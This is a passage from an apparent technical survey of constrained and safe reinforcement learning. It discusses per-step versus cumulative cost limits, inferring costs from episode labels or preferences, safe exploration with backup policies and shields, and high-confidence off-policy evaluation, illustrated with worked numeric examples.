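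*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) suggests why state-wise methods are erratic. A method that limits an average total can use a single penalty weight, $\lambda$, for unsafe behaviour. A state-wise method needs a separate weight $\lambda(s)$ for every state, so that it can be strict near a hazard and relaxed elsewhere. With infinitely many states, a neural network has to supply these weights. The weights respond late to violations and then overshoot, and a change meant for one state also alters the weights of similar states.

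Their remedy has two parts. An extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation acts immediately, while the weights catch up. The network also learns by copying a calculated target,

$$\lambda_{\text{new}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\ 0\},$$

where $F(s)$ is the discounted number of violations still to come from state $s$ and $\rho$ is the strength of the extra penalty.

Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the same base algorithm, along with other methods, on eight robot tasks. A single weight led to strong oscillations during training and severe violations on the harder tasks. An earlier method with state-wise weights also oscillated, and on the harder tasks it became so cautious that it earned little reward. The stabilised version best balanced reward and cost overall. When they kept the extra penalty but returned to the old weight updates, the oscillations grew again.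 The advantage of state-wise weights therefore seems to depend on stable training.

Their limit applies from every state, however, to a total of future violations rather than strictly to each step. To avoid too much caution, they allowed $F(s)$ to reach 0.1, so a policy could meet the limit with nearly a 10% chance of a violation at the next step. Their proof that the method finds the best policy also assumes that reward and safety vary with the policy in a convenient (concave and convex) way, which needn't be true in practice.

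### Turning a maximum into a sum

A cumulative limit becomes a limit on each step if the threshold is the remaining budget. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, convert in the other direction and express the largest single cost of an episode as a sum. The agent keeps a record $M_t$ of the largest cost before step $t$, starting at 0. Each step then has a charge equal to the amount by which its cost breaks the record:

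$$D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\ 0\}, \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.$$

Suppose the costs of an episode are 2, 1, 5, 3, 5 and 6. The charges are 2, 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 6, the largest cost. The charges always add up to the largest cost, because each charge is the increase in the highest cost so far, which starts at 0 and ends at the maximum.

Zhao and colleagues use the conversion because limiting each step separately adds one constraint per step, which makes the solution time grow almost with the cube of the episode's length. A limit on the average sum of charges is a single constraint, and algorithms for cumulative limits can be adapted to it.

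The charge depends on the state and on the record $M_t$, which, like the remaining budget, depends on earlier steps. A cost of 5 brings a charge of 3 if the record is 2 and no charge if the record is already 5. Zhao and colleagues therefore add $M_t$ to the state. The charges must also be undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the charges in the earlier example would add up to about 5.0 instead of 6.

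Their limit applies to each episode's largest cost, averaged over episodes, which again hides rare disasters. A policy whose largest cost is 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest has the same average as a policy whose largest cost is always 1. The maximum also doesn't account for repeated costs. Once an episode's largest cost reaches 5, the agent can incur a cost of 5 at every remaining step without raising the maximum.

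Zhao and colleagues prove that each policy update keeps the average maximum within its limit if the agent solves the update problem exactly. In practice, the agent estimates the quantities in that problem from samples.

If the cost must stay below a threshold at every step of every episode, the agent doesn't need the record. It can compare each cost with the threshold, as long as it looks far enough ahead.

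### When a limit on a total bounds the chance of any violation

A limit on an average total can protect single steps if the cost simply counts unsafe steps and the budget is very small. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. An episode with any unsafe step has $N \ge 1$, so

$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

If the average number of unsafe steps is at most 0.05, at most 5% of episodes contain one.

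A policy can meet a 5% limit on the probability of a violation and still exceed a limit of 0.05 on the average number of unsafe steps per episode. For example, if a policy is unsafe in 1% of episodes, for 50 steps each time, the probability is 1% but the average is 0.5. The two limits are the same only if an episode can have at most one unsafe step. Geibel and Wysotzki could write a probability as an expected sum because their error states end the episode.

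Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to discounted totals. Suppose an episode has $n$ steps and the aim is a violation probability of at most $\delta$. They allow an average of $\delta/n$ unsafe steps per step and discount both the unsafe steps and the allowance. They then prove that

$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le \delta\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^{-k}.$$

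Without discounting, $\kappa = 1$ and the guarantee is exactly $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, ten steps and $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is about 5.2%. With 500 steps, $\kappa$ is about 30 and the bound is about 150%, which guarantees nothing. Discounting gives late violations very little weight, so a policy can commit them and still satisfy the limit. A designer can restore the guarantee by dividing the allowance by $\kappa$, but this makes the limit much stricter.

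Mestres and colleagues used a cumulative cost in their experiments even though they wanted to limit the probability of a violation. Training directly on whether an episode contained any violation tended to stall, possibly because that signal gives little information about which steps went wrong. Their per-step cost also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region, which gives the agent an earlier warning.

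In one task, Mestres and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid robot to squat without its base dropping below 0.4 metres. Their method was safer than CPO and performed better. It was also safer than PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a penalty weight to limit an average total, and performed about as well. An ordinary algorithm did equally well with the right fixed safety penalty, but the right penalty varied a lot between tasks. They also ran learned policies on a real humanoid and a real drone. They acknowledge that the experiments didn't meet all the assumptions of their proofs.

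So a cumulative limit isn't necessarily weak on single-step dangers. Much depends on how small its budget is.

### Matching the limit to the danger

The right limit depends on what causes the damage:

| Cause of damage | Example | What to limit | What the check needs besides the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single step | Too much torque in a robot's joint | The cost of every step | Nothing, if it looks far enough ahead |
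| The sum of many steps | Wear on a bearing | The total in every episode | The remaining budget |
| A long unbroken exposure | Breathing fumes | The longest run of unsafe steps | The length of the current run |
| An accident that the designer accepts with a small probability | A collision | The probability per episode | The risk of the whole policy |

Some problems need both a per-state limit and a limit on the total. The patient on the drug, for example, needs a ceiling of 50 mg per dose and a limit of 300 mg on the total, because neither implies the other.

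One limit is enough in two cases. A low enough limit on every step also keeps the total within its limit, but with ten doses the limit per dose would be 30 mg, which might be too weak to work. If costs are never negative and the limit on the total is no larger than the per-step limit, the limit on the total also keeps every step within its limit, because no single cost can exceed the total.

When both limits are necessary, the check can cap each dose at the smaller of the ceiling and the remaining budget. After six doses of 40 mg, 60 mg remain, so the next dose can be at most 50 mg, the ceiling. After a seventh dose of 40 mg, only 20 mg remain, so the eighth can be at most 20 mg. If the treatment can't end safely without a final dose of 30 mg, the check must reserve that amount from the start. The seventh dose can then be at most 30 mg, although each limit alone would allow 50 mg.

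## What if harm is observed only at the end of the episode?

To track its remaining budget, the agent must observe a cost after every step, and often nobody can supply one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) give the example of a self-driving car. A person asked to score every action in every situation might refuse or take too long, but could easily score a whole drive. Similarly, the mechanic on the test bench may look at the part only after the tenth step, and report its total wear or just whether it has cracked. The agent then has to infer the step costs from these reports, which don't always contain enough information.

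### The same return from different steps

Suppose an undiscounted episode has two steps and a return of 0. The rewards may have been −2 and +2, or 0 and 0. A per-state check with a threshold of −1 should stop the step with reward −2 and allow both steps with reward 0, but the return doesn't show which case it is.

More episodes don't always settle the question. Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent during training, which is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which additions leave the best policy unchanged. One can attach an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. This never changes which policy is best, while an addition of any other form may do so in some tasks. Over an episode, the additions cancel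 except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is 0 at the start and end of every episode, the returns don't change. In the two-step episode, a potential of 2 in the middle state changes the rewards from −2 and +2 to 0 and 0.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that unlimited data doesn't remove this ambiguity. Even if an agent knows the exact return of every possible episode, it can determine the rewards only up to shaping with a potential of 0 in the starting states. It can't determine the rewards of transitions that no episode can reach at all.

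All these reward functions have the same best policies, so an agent that only maximizes average return does equally well with any of them. A check on single steps can fail, since the learned rewards for those steps may be wrong. Whether a budget check works depends on whether it counts future costs. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step really costs 2 and the second costs nothing, but the agent has learned costs of 0 and 2. A check that only compares the next cost with the remaining budget allows the first step, and the episode exceeds its budget at once. The corrected budget rule, which also counts the least cost still to come, blocks the step because 0 + 2 is more than 1. In general, without discounting, shaping raises the learned running total in a state by $\Phi(s)$ and lowers the learned cost-to-go by the same amount, so the errors cancel when the rule adds the two.

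### One equation per episode

Efroni and colleagues recover step rewards from totals by least squares, and the same method works for costs. Let $\hat d_k$ be the list of how often each pair of state and action occurred in episode $k$, and let $\hat V_k$ be the episode's total. If $r$ is the list of unknown step rewards, each episode gives one noisy equation, $\hat d_k \cdot r \approx \hat V_k$. The estimate after $k$ episodes is

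$$\hat r_k = \left(\sum_{l=1}^{k} \hat d_l \hat d_l^{\top} + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \sum_{l=1}^{k} \hat d_l \hat V_l,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda > 0$ keeps the estimates close to 0 where the data don't determine them.

Suppose the mechanic measures total wear, and let $p$ and $h$ be the unknown wear from a probe and a hold. An episode with two probes gives $2p + 8h = 2$, and one with three probes gives $3p + 7h = 3$. Together they give the correct values, $p = 1$ and $h = 0$. If the agent always probes three times, however, it gets only the second equation. Minimum-norm least squares then estimates about 0.16 for a probe and 0.36 for a hold. These estimates give the correct total for a three-probe episode, but they give 1.6 for ten probes instead of 10. A budget check that relied on them would allow all ten probes, which would crack the part.

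Similarly, if the agent always visits two states together, it can learn only the sum of their costs. If one costs 0 and the other 2, least squares assigns 1 to each, and a check with a limit of 1.5 per step would miss the dangerous state. The ambiguity from potential shaping arises for the same reason. In the two-step episode, the agent enters the middle state as often as it leaves it, so no data can separate the reward for entering from the reward for leaving.

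Efroni and colleagues also prove a bound on the estimation error that is tight for combinations of steps resembling past episodes and loose for others. A cautious check could use the upper end of each estimate, as MASE does with its margins. After many three-probe episodes, the margin would be narrow for another three-probe episode but wide for one with ten probes, so the check would block the ten-probe episode.

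To learn efficiently, their practical algorithm adds random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where there is less data, and then follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. This makes the agent try different combinations of steps. The method assumes a finite number of states and actions, a fixed episode length, and an episode total equal to the sum of the step rewards. The agent must also see which states and actions occurred.

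With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, the regret over $K$ episodes is at most of order

$$S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, if the agent must also learn where actions lead. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the bound on average regret falls below 1 per episode only after about six trillion episodes. If the agent observes every step's reward, the best known bounds get there after about 40,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and Efroni and colleagues leave open how far one can tighten theirs. They also concern lost reward, not safety.

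Feedback can be finer or coarser than an episode total. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), the agent receives either the segment's total or a yes-or-no verdict after each of $m$ equal segments. With one segment, this is feedback on the whole episode, and with as many segments as steps, the totals are ordinary step rewards. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) prove that an agent can learn from a single good-or-bad label per episode, provided that the labels follow a statistical model whose form the agent knows. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends this to a score with several levels, assuming that a known list of features describes each episode.

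A verdict at the end of the episode narrows down the costs even less than a total does. If holding has zero cost and the budget is 3, any probe cost above 0.75 and up to 1 gives the same verdicts on the test bench, because three probes fit the budget and four don't. This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as all probes are alike. If there were also lighter probes, the check would depend on how much of the budget an ordinary probe uses.

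### Spreading the return over the steps

Learning from a single reward at the end of a long episode is slow, because the reward doesn't indicate which actions led to it. Return redistribution replaces that reward with per-step rewards that add up to the same return. If the sums match in every episode, the best policy stays the same.

The simplest version gives each step an equal share of the episode's return. An episode with nine rewards of 0 and one of −1.1 then has ten rewards of −0.11, and a threshold of −1 no longer detects the fatal transition.

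*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) trains a network to predict the reward at each step, assuming that these rewards add up to the episode's return. Adding up the predictions for a very long episode takes a lot of computation, so the method adds up a random sample of them and scales up the sum. For an episode of 1,000 steps with a return of 50, the predictions for 100 random steps should add up to about 5.

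This sampling favours equal rewards within an episode, because the average squared error of a scaled-up sample is the squared error of the full sum plus the variance from sampling, which is 0 only if all the predicted rewards in the episode are equal. Smooth rewards help the agent learn, but they can hide a single dangerous step, so redistributed rewards are a poor basis for per-step limits.

### Labels on whole episodes

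A person may find it easier to judge whether an episode was safe than to say how much harm it did. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use such judgments to learn a cost of 0 or 1 for each state and action. In their method, RLSF, an evaluator sees an episode, or a segment of one, and labels it unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step.

The natural model multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe. Over long episodes the product collapses. If each of 1,000 steps is safe with probability 0.99, the product is about 0.00004, which makes training unstable. RLSF therefore gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on single steps. With enough data, the estimated probability that a step is safe approaches

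$$p(s,a) = \frac{d_g(s,a)}{d_g(s,a) + d_b(s,a)},$$

where $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often the step occurs in safe and unsafe segments. If $p$ is below one half, the step gets a cost of 1.

An unsafe step never occurs in a safe segment, so the method always flags it. A safe step also gets a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. For example, if 60% of episodes are unsafe and the label covers the whole episode, a harmless first step that every episode shares is flagged as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prove that the learned cost is never lower than the true cost, so a policy that stays within its limit under the learned cost also stays within it under the true cost. The proof requires that every state and action has appeared in the labelled data.

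A simulated half-cheetah trained with labels on whole episodes broke its speed limit in 0.06% of steps and earned a reward of 2,113, compared with 2,787 for the best run of a method that knew the true cost. The overestimate of the cost was larger in a task where a car-like robot had to circle inside a boundary, and the reward was 9.4 instead of 14.3. Raising the cost limit to compensate improved the reward, but the guarantee holds only if the increase is no larger than the error, which the designer can't measure in advance.

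The RLSF experiments used single-step labels in the driving tasks, because an untrained agent was so unsafe that nearly every long segment would have been unsafe. They also used single-step labels in tasks where obstacles were small and contact was brief. A script generated all the labels from the true cost. RLSF requested labels only for episodes that contained enough new states, which came to about 1,950 labels on average in one comparison.

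RLSF assumes that an unsafe step exists. On the test bench, no single probe is unsafe, so RLSF forbids every probe if most probes occurred in episodes with a crack, and allows them all otherwise.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, do not use step costs. They label whole episodes as good or bad by reward and total cost, and train the agent to imitate the good ones and avoid the bad ones. They argue that estimates of the cost at each state tend to be too high or too low. But their method produces no step costs that a designer could use to check another policy. It also did worse when Chirra and colleagues tested it with labels in place of known costs. A simulated point robot trained this way left its permitted area in 35% of steps, compared with 1.9% for RLSF, even though the imitation method received a label for every episode.

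### Comparing two episodes

People can also compare two episodes and pick the safer one. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn costs from such comparisons with a method called PbCRL. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers episode $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ depends on the difference between their estimated total costs:

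$$\mathbb{P}(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\left(\hat C(\tau_2) - \hat C(\tau_1)\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

If two episodes have totals of 1 and 3, the person prefers the first with probability 0.88. Comparisons alone can't locate the limit, because adding the same amount to every total leaves these probabilities unchanged. PbCRL therefore also collects a safe-or-unsafe label for each episode and places the limit at an estimated total of 0.

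A model can rank and classify every episode correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the limit on the average cost is 20, nine episodes have a cost of 10 each, and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, which exceeds the limit. A model that scores the nine safe episodes −1 and the unsafe one +5 ranks them correctly and puts each on the right side of 0, but its average score is −0.4, so the policy looks safe.

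Li and colleagues expect this error to be common, because one collision often leads to others, so a few episodes have very high costs. To correct it, they add a "dead zone" of width $\delta$, replacing $\sigma(\hat C)$ with $\sigma(\hat C - \delta)$ in the training loss for unsafe episodes. This pushes the estimated total further above 0. They prove that the dead zone raises the estimates for unsafe episodes, but not that the raised estimates are accurate. The proof also treats each episode's estimate as a separate number, although one network produces them all. Another term in the loss encourages the model to spread its estimates out, so that the agent gets a clearer signal.

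Training takes 20,000 queries. The cost model learns from 18,000 of them before the agent starts, and the other 2,000 come from the agent's own episodes. During that second stage, the algorithm adjusts $\delta$ until the share of episodes the model classifies as unsafe matches the share labeled unsafe.

The table shows results on two tasks in which a simulated robot must reach targets or press buttons without hitting obstacles. Each number is an average over five training runs.

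| Method | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: reward | Button: cost (limit 40) | Button: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost | 20.7 | 23.5 | 38.3 | 9.0 |
| PbCRL | 18.5 | 23.4 | 37.5 | 8.7 |
| Bradley–Terry without a dead zone | 27.0 | 24.3 | 50.8 | 9.0 |
| RLSF | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.3 | −2.0 |

The plain Bradley–Terry model underestimated the cost, so its agent exceeded the limit by about a quarter or more, even though its learned cost stayed near the learned limit. This model still classified 82% of episodes correctly on the Button task, compared with 80% for PbCRL, so accuracy on labels is a poor test of a learned safeguard. RLSF overestimated the cost. On the Goal task, its learned total was about 90 when the true total was 8, and its agent gave up most of its reward.

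PbCRL's results depend on favourable data. The 18,000 early queries used episodes from an agent trained with the true cost, which nobody would have in a real application, and a script answered them using the true cost and limit. PbCRL's cost on the Goal task also depended on the starting width of the dead zone, falling from 27.5 at a width of 0.1 to 18.5 at 1 and 16.5 at 2. With 10% of preference labels wrong, the distance between PbCRL's modelled cost distribution and the true one roughly doubled on the Goal task, and with 30% wrong, PbCRL was no better than the plain model. The only experiment with human preferences involved text from a small language model, where PbCRL had the highest harmlessness score of the four methods.

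### When the harm is not a sum

Least squares, RLSF and PbCRL all estimate a cost that depends only on the current state and action. Some harm doesn't have that form, such as the harm from one long exposure to fumes. Another example is leaving the lane, which a driver may do to avoid an animal but not on a clear road at high speed.

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, use a network that reads the episode in order and updates a summary of what has happened so far. At each step it outputs a factor $\hat P_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the estimated probability that the episode is still acceptable:

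$$\mathbb{P}(\text{no violation up to step } t) \approx \prod_{k=0}^{t} \hat P_k.$$

If the estimate is 0.9 after the third probe on the test bench and 0.09 after the fourth, the fourth probe's factor is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. The same action in the same state can get different factors at different times because the summary can count earlier probes. The policy must keep the average product of an episode's factors above a chosen level, such as 0.9. The method needs no cost function or budget.

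TraCeS assumes that a violation is permanent, so it doesn't suit losses that a later gain can make up, such as a reward of −4 followed by one of +5. Low and colleagues describe the factors as useful substitutes for step costs, not as recovered true costs.

Labels on whole episodes don't determine the factors either. A network that reads the whole history could output 1 at every step except the last, where it outputs the correct label. It would fit all the labels, but a check that used its factors would never stop an episode in time. Labels at intermediate points help prevent this. If an episode is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation must have occurred between steps 21 and 40. TraCeS can learn from such labels.

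In simulations on 12 tasks, TraCeS learned policies that met a cost limit without being given the cost or the limit. It learned from labels that a script derived from both, and it needed far fewer labels than another method that wasn't given them either.

*Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) also trains a model to evaluate whole episodes, using records of harmful side effects. The learned model then constrains planning. The method works better when it also has a model of the environment.

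### Harmful episodes have to be in the data

If the mechanic has only seen intact parts, a cost of 0 for every probe fits all the "safe" reports, and the check will allow a fourth probe. A method can therefore learn the cost of harm only after someone or something has caused it.

The agents in Efroni et al. and Chatterji et al. learn from their own episodes, including the bad ones. RLSF and TraCeS also collect labels as the agent trains, so they suit simulators better than real equipment. Other methods use earlier records. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) stores episodes from an agent that learned without any safety limit, then uses their labels to train a model that takes the history as input. PbCRL takes nine-tenths of its queries from stored data.

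Stored episodes cover only what an earlier agent did, and a new policy may reach states they don't include. When Li and colleagues left out the 2,000 later queries, the agent's cost on the Goal task rose from 18.5 to 22.7, above the limit of 20. A designer can also use stored episodes to test a policy before running it, but the same gap in coverage limits such tests.

Safe episodes alone can still justify some actions. Suppose every action has a fixed but unknown cost, the costs add up, and episodes with no probes and with three probes were both safe. An episode with two probes and eight holds combines two-thirds of the three-probe episode with one-third of the no-probe episode. Its total cost is therefore a weighted average of two totals within the budget, so it is also safe, whatever the individual costs are. No such average contains four probes, so these two episodes can't establish that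 a fourth is safe.

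## How can exploration be kept safe when the danger is in the total?

An agent can't learn from safe episodes alone that a fourth probe cracks the part, but if it is free to try anything, it learns this by cracking one. The designer has to allow an amount of exploration between these extremes, and how the agent explores also matters.

Suppose the agent on the test bench normally holds, and explores with the $\varepsilon$-greedy method at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It then probes with probability 0.05 at each step, and makes four or more probes in about one episode in a thousand. An agent that plans to keep probing until it understands the part will crack it in the first episode. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that exploration that follows one plan over many steps could do more harm than random exploration, since "a coherently chosen bad policy may be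 more insidious than mere random actions". When the danger is in the total, this is because planned probes accumulate within one episode, which random probes rarely do.

One remedy needs a trusted policy. The agent may take any action from which the trusted policy could still recover, so a helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull out in time. With a budget for the whole episode, recovering means finishing the episode within the budget.

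### Explore, then hand over

The corrected budget rule, which reserves the unavoidable future cost in advance, turns into a simple loop if the designer has a backup policy. Let $K^b(s)$ be the most that the backup policy could still cost from state $s$ to the end of the episode. One episode then runs as follows:

1. Set the cost so far to 0.
2. Let the exploring policy propose an action.
3. Add the cost so far, the cost of the proposed action, and the highest $K^b(s')$ among the states $s'$ that the action can lead to.
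4. If the sum is within the budget $d$, carry out the action, record its cost and go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise, give control to the backup policy for the rest of the episode.

As with the corrected rule, no episode exceeds the budget if the backup policy can finish within it from the starting state. This holds whatever the exploring policy does.

On the test bench, the backup policy always holds, so $K^b$ is 0 everywhere and all 176 safe episodes are still possible.

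A backup policy with a cost of its own leaves less room. Suppose the mechanic's procedure requires one load at step ten, whatever happened before. The cost-to-go is then 1 after each of the first nine steps. Here is an episode in which the explorer wants to probe at steps one, two and five:

| Step | Proposed action | Cost so far | Cost of action | Backup's cost-to-go | Sum | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
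| 1 | probe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | probe |
| 2 | probe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | probe |
| 3 | hold | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | hold |
| 4 | hold | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | hold |
| 5 | probe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | backup takes over and holds |
| 6–9 | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | – | backup holds |
| 10 | – | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | backup applies the required load |

The total is 3. A check that ignored the cost-to-go would have allowed the probe at step five, and the required load at step ten would then have cracked the part.

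Handing control to the backup policy for the rest of the episode can waste budget. If the agent has used 2.5 units and proposes an action of cost 1, the handover leaves half a unit unused, although a lower-cost exploratory action would have fitted. The loop can instead reject only that action, let the backup policy act for one step and then return control to the explorer. The guarantee holds either way, because the loop checks every action.

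### When the agent has to estimate the backup's cost

In a real task the agent rarely knows $K^b$. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, build the loop into a learning algorithm, SOOPER, that estimates it. Their backup policy comes from a simulator or from old data, and they call it the prior policy. The agent learns a model of its surroundings that also gives its own uncertainty, and it inflates the cost of every uncertain step:

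$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, $\lambda$ is a penalty weight, and the prior policy acts after the first action. The agent may carry out its own action only if the discounted cost so far plus $\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)$ is below the budget.

Suppose the budget is 3 and the prior policy's true cost from here on is 1. If uncertainty adds 1.5 to the estimate, the agent has 0.5 left for exploration. Once more data has cut that addition to 0.2, it has 1.8 left.

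The agent does its riskier practice inside the learned model. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives as its reward a cautious estimate of the return the prior policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 40 and the agent could safely earn 60 on its own, it learns to avoid the hand-over. A bonus for visiting uncertain states leads it to gather the data that will make the check less strict.

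Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of learning. Because this guarantee covers an average, the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the budget. They also prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Even the average looks doubtful to me when outcomes are random, and

 a small example shows why. Let the budget for the average be 1, and ignore discounting. The agent's first action leads, with equal probability, to a state where a cost of 1.8 is unavoidable or to a state where the prior policy would cost nothing. The expected cost is 0.9, so the action passes. After the bad outcome, the prior policy takes over and the episode costs 1.8. After the good outcome, the cost so far is still 0, so the agent may take an action of cost 0.9. The average is $(1.8 + 0.9)/2 = 1.35$,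 although every action passed the check.

The check restores the allowance after good luck but can't undo costs already incurred after bad luck. To keep the average at 1, the agent could incur a cost of at most 0.2 after the good outcome. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics with bell-shaped noise instead of a coin flip, but these conditions don't seem to rule the problem out. The loop with the worst-case $K^b$ avoids the problem by blocking the first action, because that action could lead to a cost of 1.8.

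Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five tasks, training prior policies in simulators with deliberately wrong physics and then continuing to learn under the right physics. On every task, SOOPER kept its average cost, estimated from batches of 128 episodes, within the limit throughout learning. It did at least about as well as any competing method that also met the limit. The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car, making 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five runs, the car stayed within its cost limit during training and ended up earning about twice the reward of its prior policy.

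### Other rules for when to switch

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, use the state alone to decide whether the learned policy may act. Their backup policy is a simple controller with a known set of states that it never leaves once inside. Before each action, a statistical model predicts a region of likely states for each step if the learned policy acted once and the backup policy then acted for $N$ steps. The learned policy may act only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies inside the backup's set.

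If the check fails with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, the probability of any failure in an episode is at most the sum of the $\varepsilon_t$. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, a bound of $10^{-4}$ on each of 1,000 steps guarantees at least a 90% chance of an episode without failure. The guarantee requires a well-calibrated model, and the method violated limits early in training, before the model had enough data.

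On the test bench this shield would never intervene, because the state doesn't record earlier probes. If the designer adds the cost so far to the state and calls a state safe when that cost is at most 3, the shield does the same job as the hand-over loop.

A different rule rations the budget over time. The method in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, called CPSS, divides the remaining budget $b_t$ by the number of steps left and lets an action pass only if its cost is at most

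$$\tau_t = \frac{b_t}{T - t + \epsilon},$$

where $t$ counts from 0 and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In heavy or changing traffic, a further factor lowers the threshold.

This rule never exceeds the budget, since each action can cost at most a share of what remains. But it suits costs that come in small amounts. On the test bench, the threshold starts at 0.3 and stays below 1 for the first seven steps, so the agent can't probe during them. Without $\epsilon$, it can probe only at the last three steps, which allows 8 of the 176 safe episodes, no better than a check based only on the step number. With $\epsilon$, the threshold at step eight is just under 1, so the agent can probe only at the last two steps.

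CPSS also doesn't look ahead. Its guarantee assumes that there is always an action within the threshold, which is false in the corridor with a costly exit. In four simulated driving tasks, adding CPSS to a driving policy that had no shield reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of tracking the budget from the effect of refusing to drive too close to other cars.

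### Testing a new policy on old data

The hand-over loop needs a cost after every step. When the harm becomes known only at the end of the episode, the designer can instead evaluate a new policy on data from past episodes, and run it only if that data shows it is good enough.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a lower bound on a new policy's expected return without running it. The method reweights each old return $G$ by how much more or less likely the new policy was to produce that episode:

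$$\hat G = G \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

On average, $\hat G$ equals the new policy's expected return if the old policy sometimes tried every action the new one would take. Suppose the old policy probes with probability 0.2 at each step and the new one with probability 0.3. Each probe multiplies the weight by 1.5, and each hold multiplies it by 0.875. A ten-step episode with two probes gets a weight of about 0.77, and one with ten probes gets about 57.7.

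These rare, heavy weights make the estimate unreliable. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average of $n$ independent estimates that span a range $b$ is within

$$b\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

of the true value. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the designer wants an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. Running the new policy itself would take 738 episodes. With old episodes, $b$ is 57.7 and the number rises to about 2.5 million. For episodes of twenty steps it would be about 8 billion, because the largest weight grows exponentially with length.

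Better bounds need less data, but *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* notes that strict confidence intervals are usually too pessimistic and that researchers use approximate ones in practice. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) also accepts approximate guarantees, which it gets by resampling the data and learning models of the environment from it.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turns the bound into a learning procedure. The user picks a minimum performance and a probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. It can repeat this after each new batch of episodes, but the risks add up over updates. With $\delta = 5\%$ and twenty updates, the bound on the chance of at least one bad update reaches 100%, so a designer who wants 5% overall has to use 0.25%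 for each update.

### Staying with the old policy where data is thin

Later methods compare the new policy with the old one state by state. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the aim as finding a policy that, with high probability, performs at most $\zeta$ worse than the old one. One method, SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), departs from the old policy only where the data contains enough examples.

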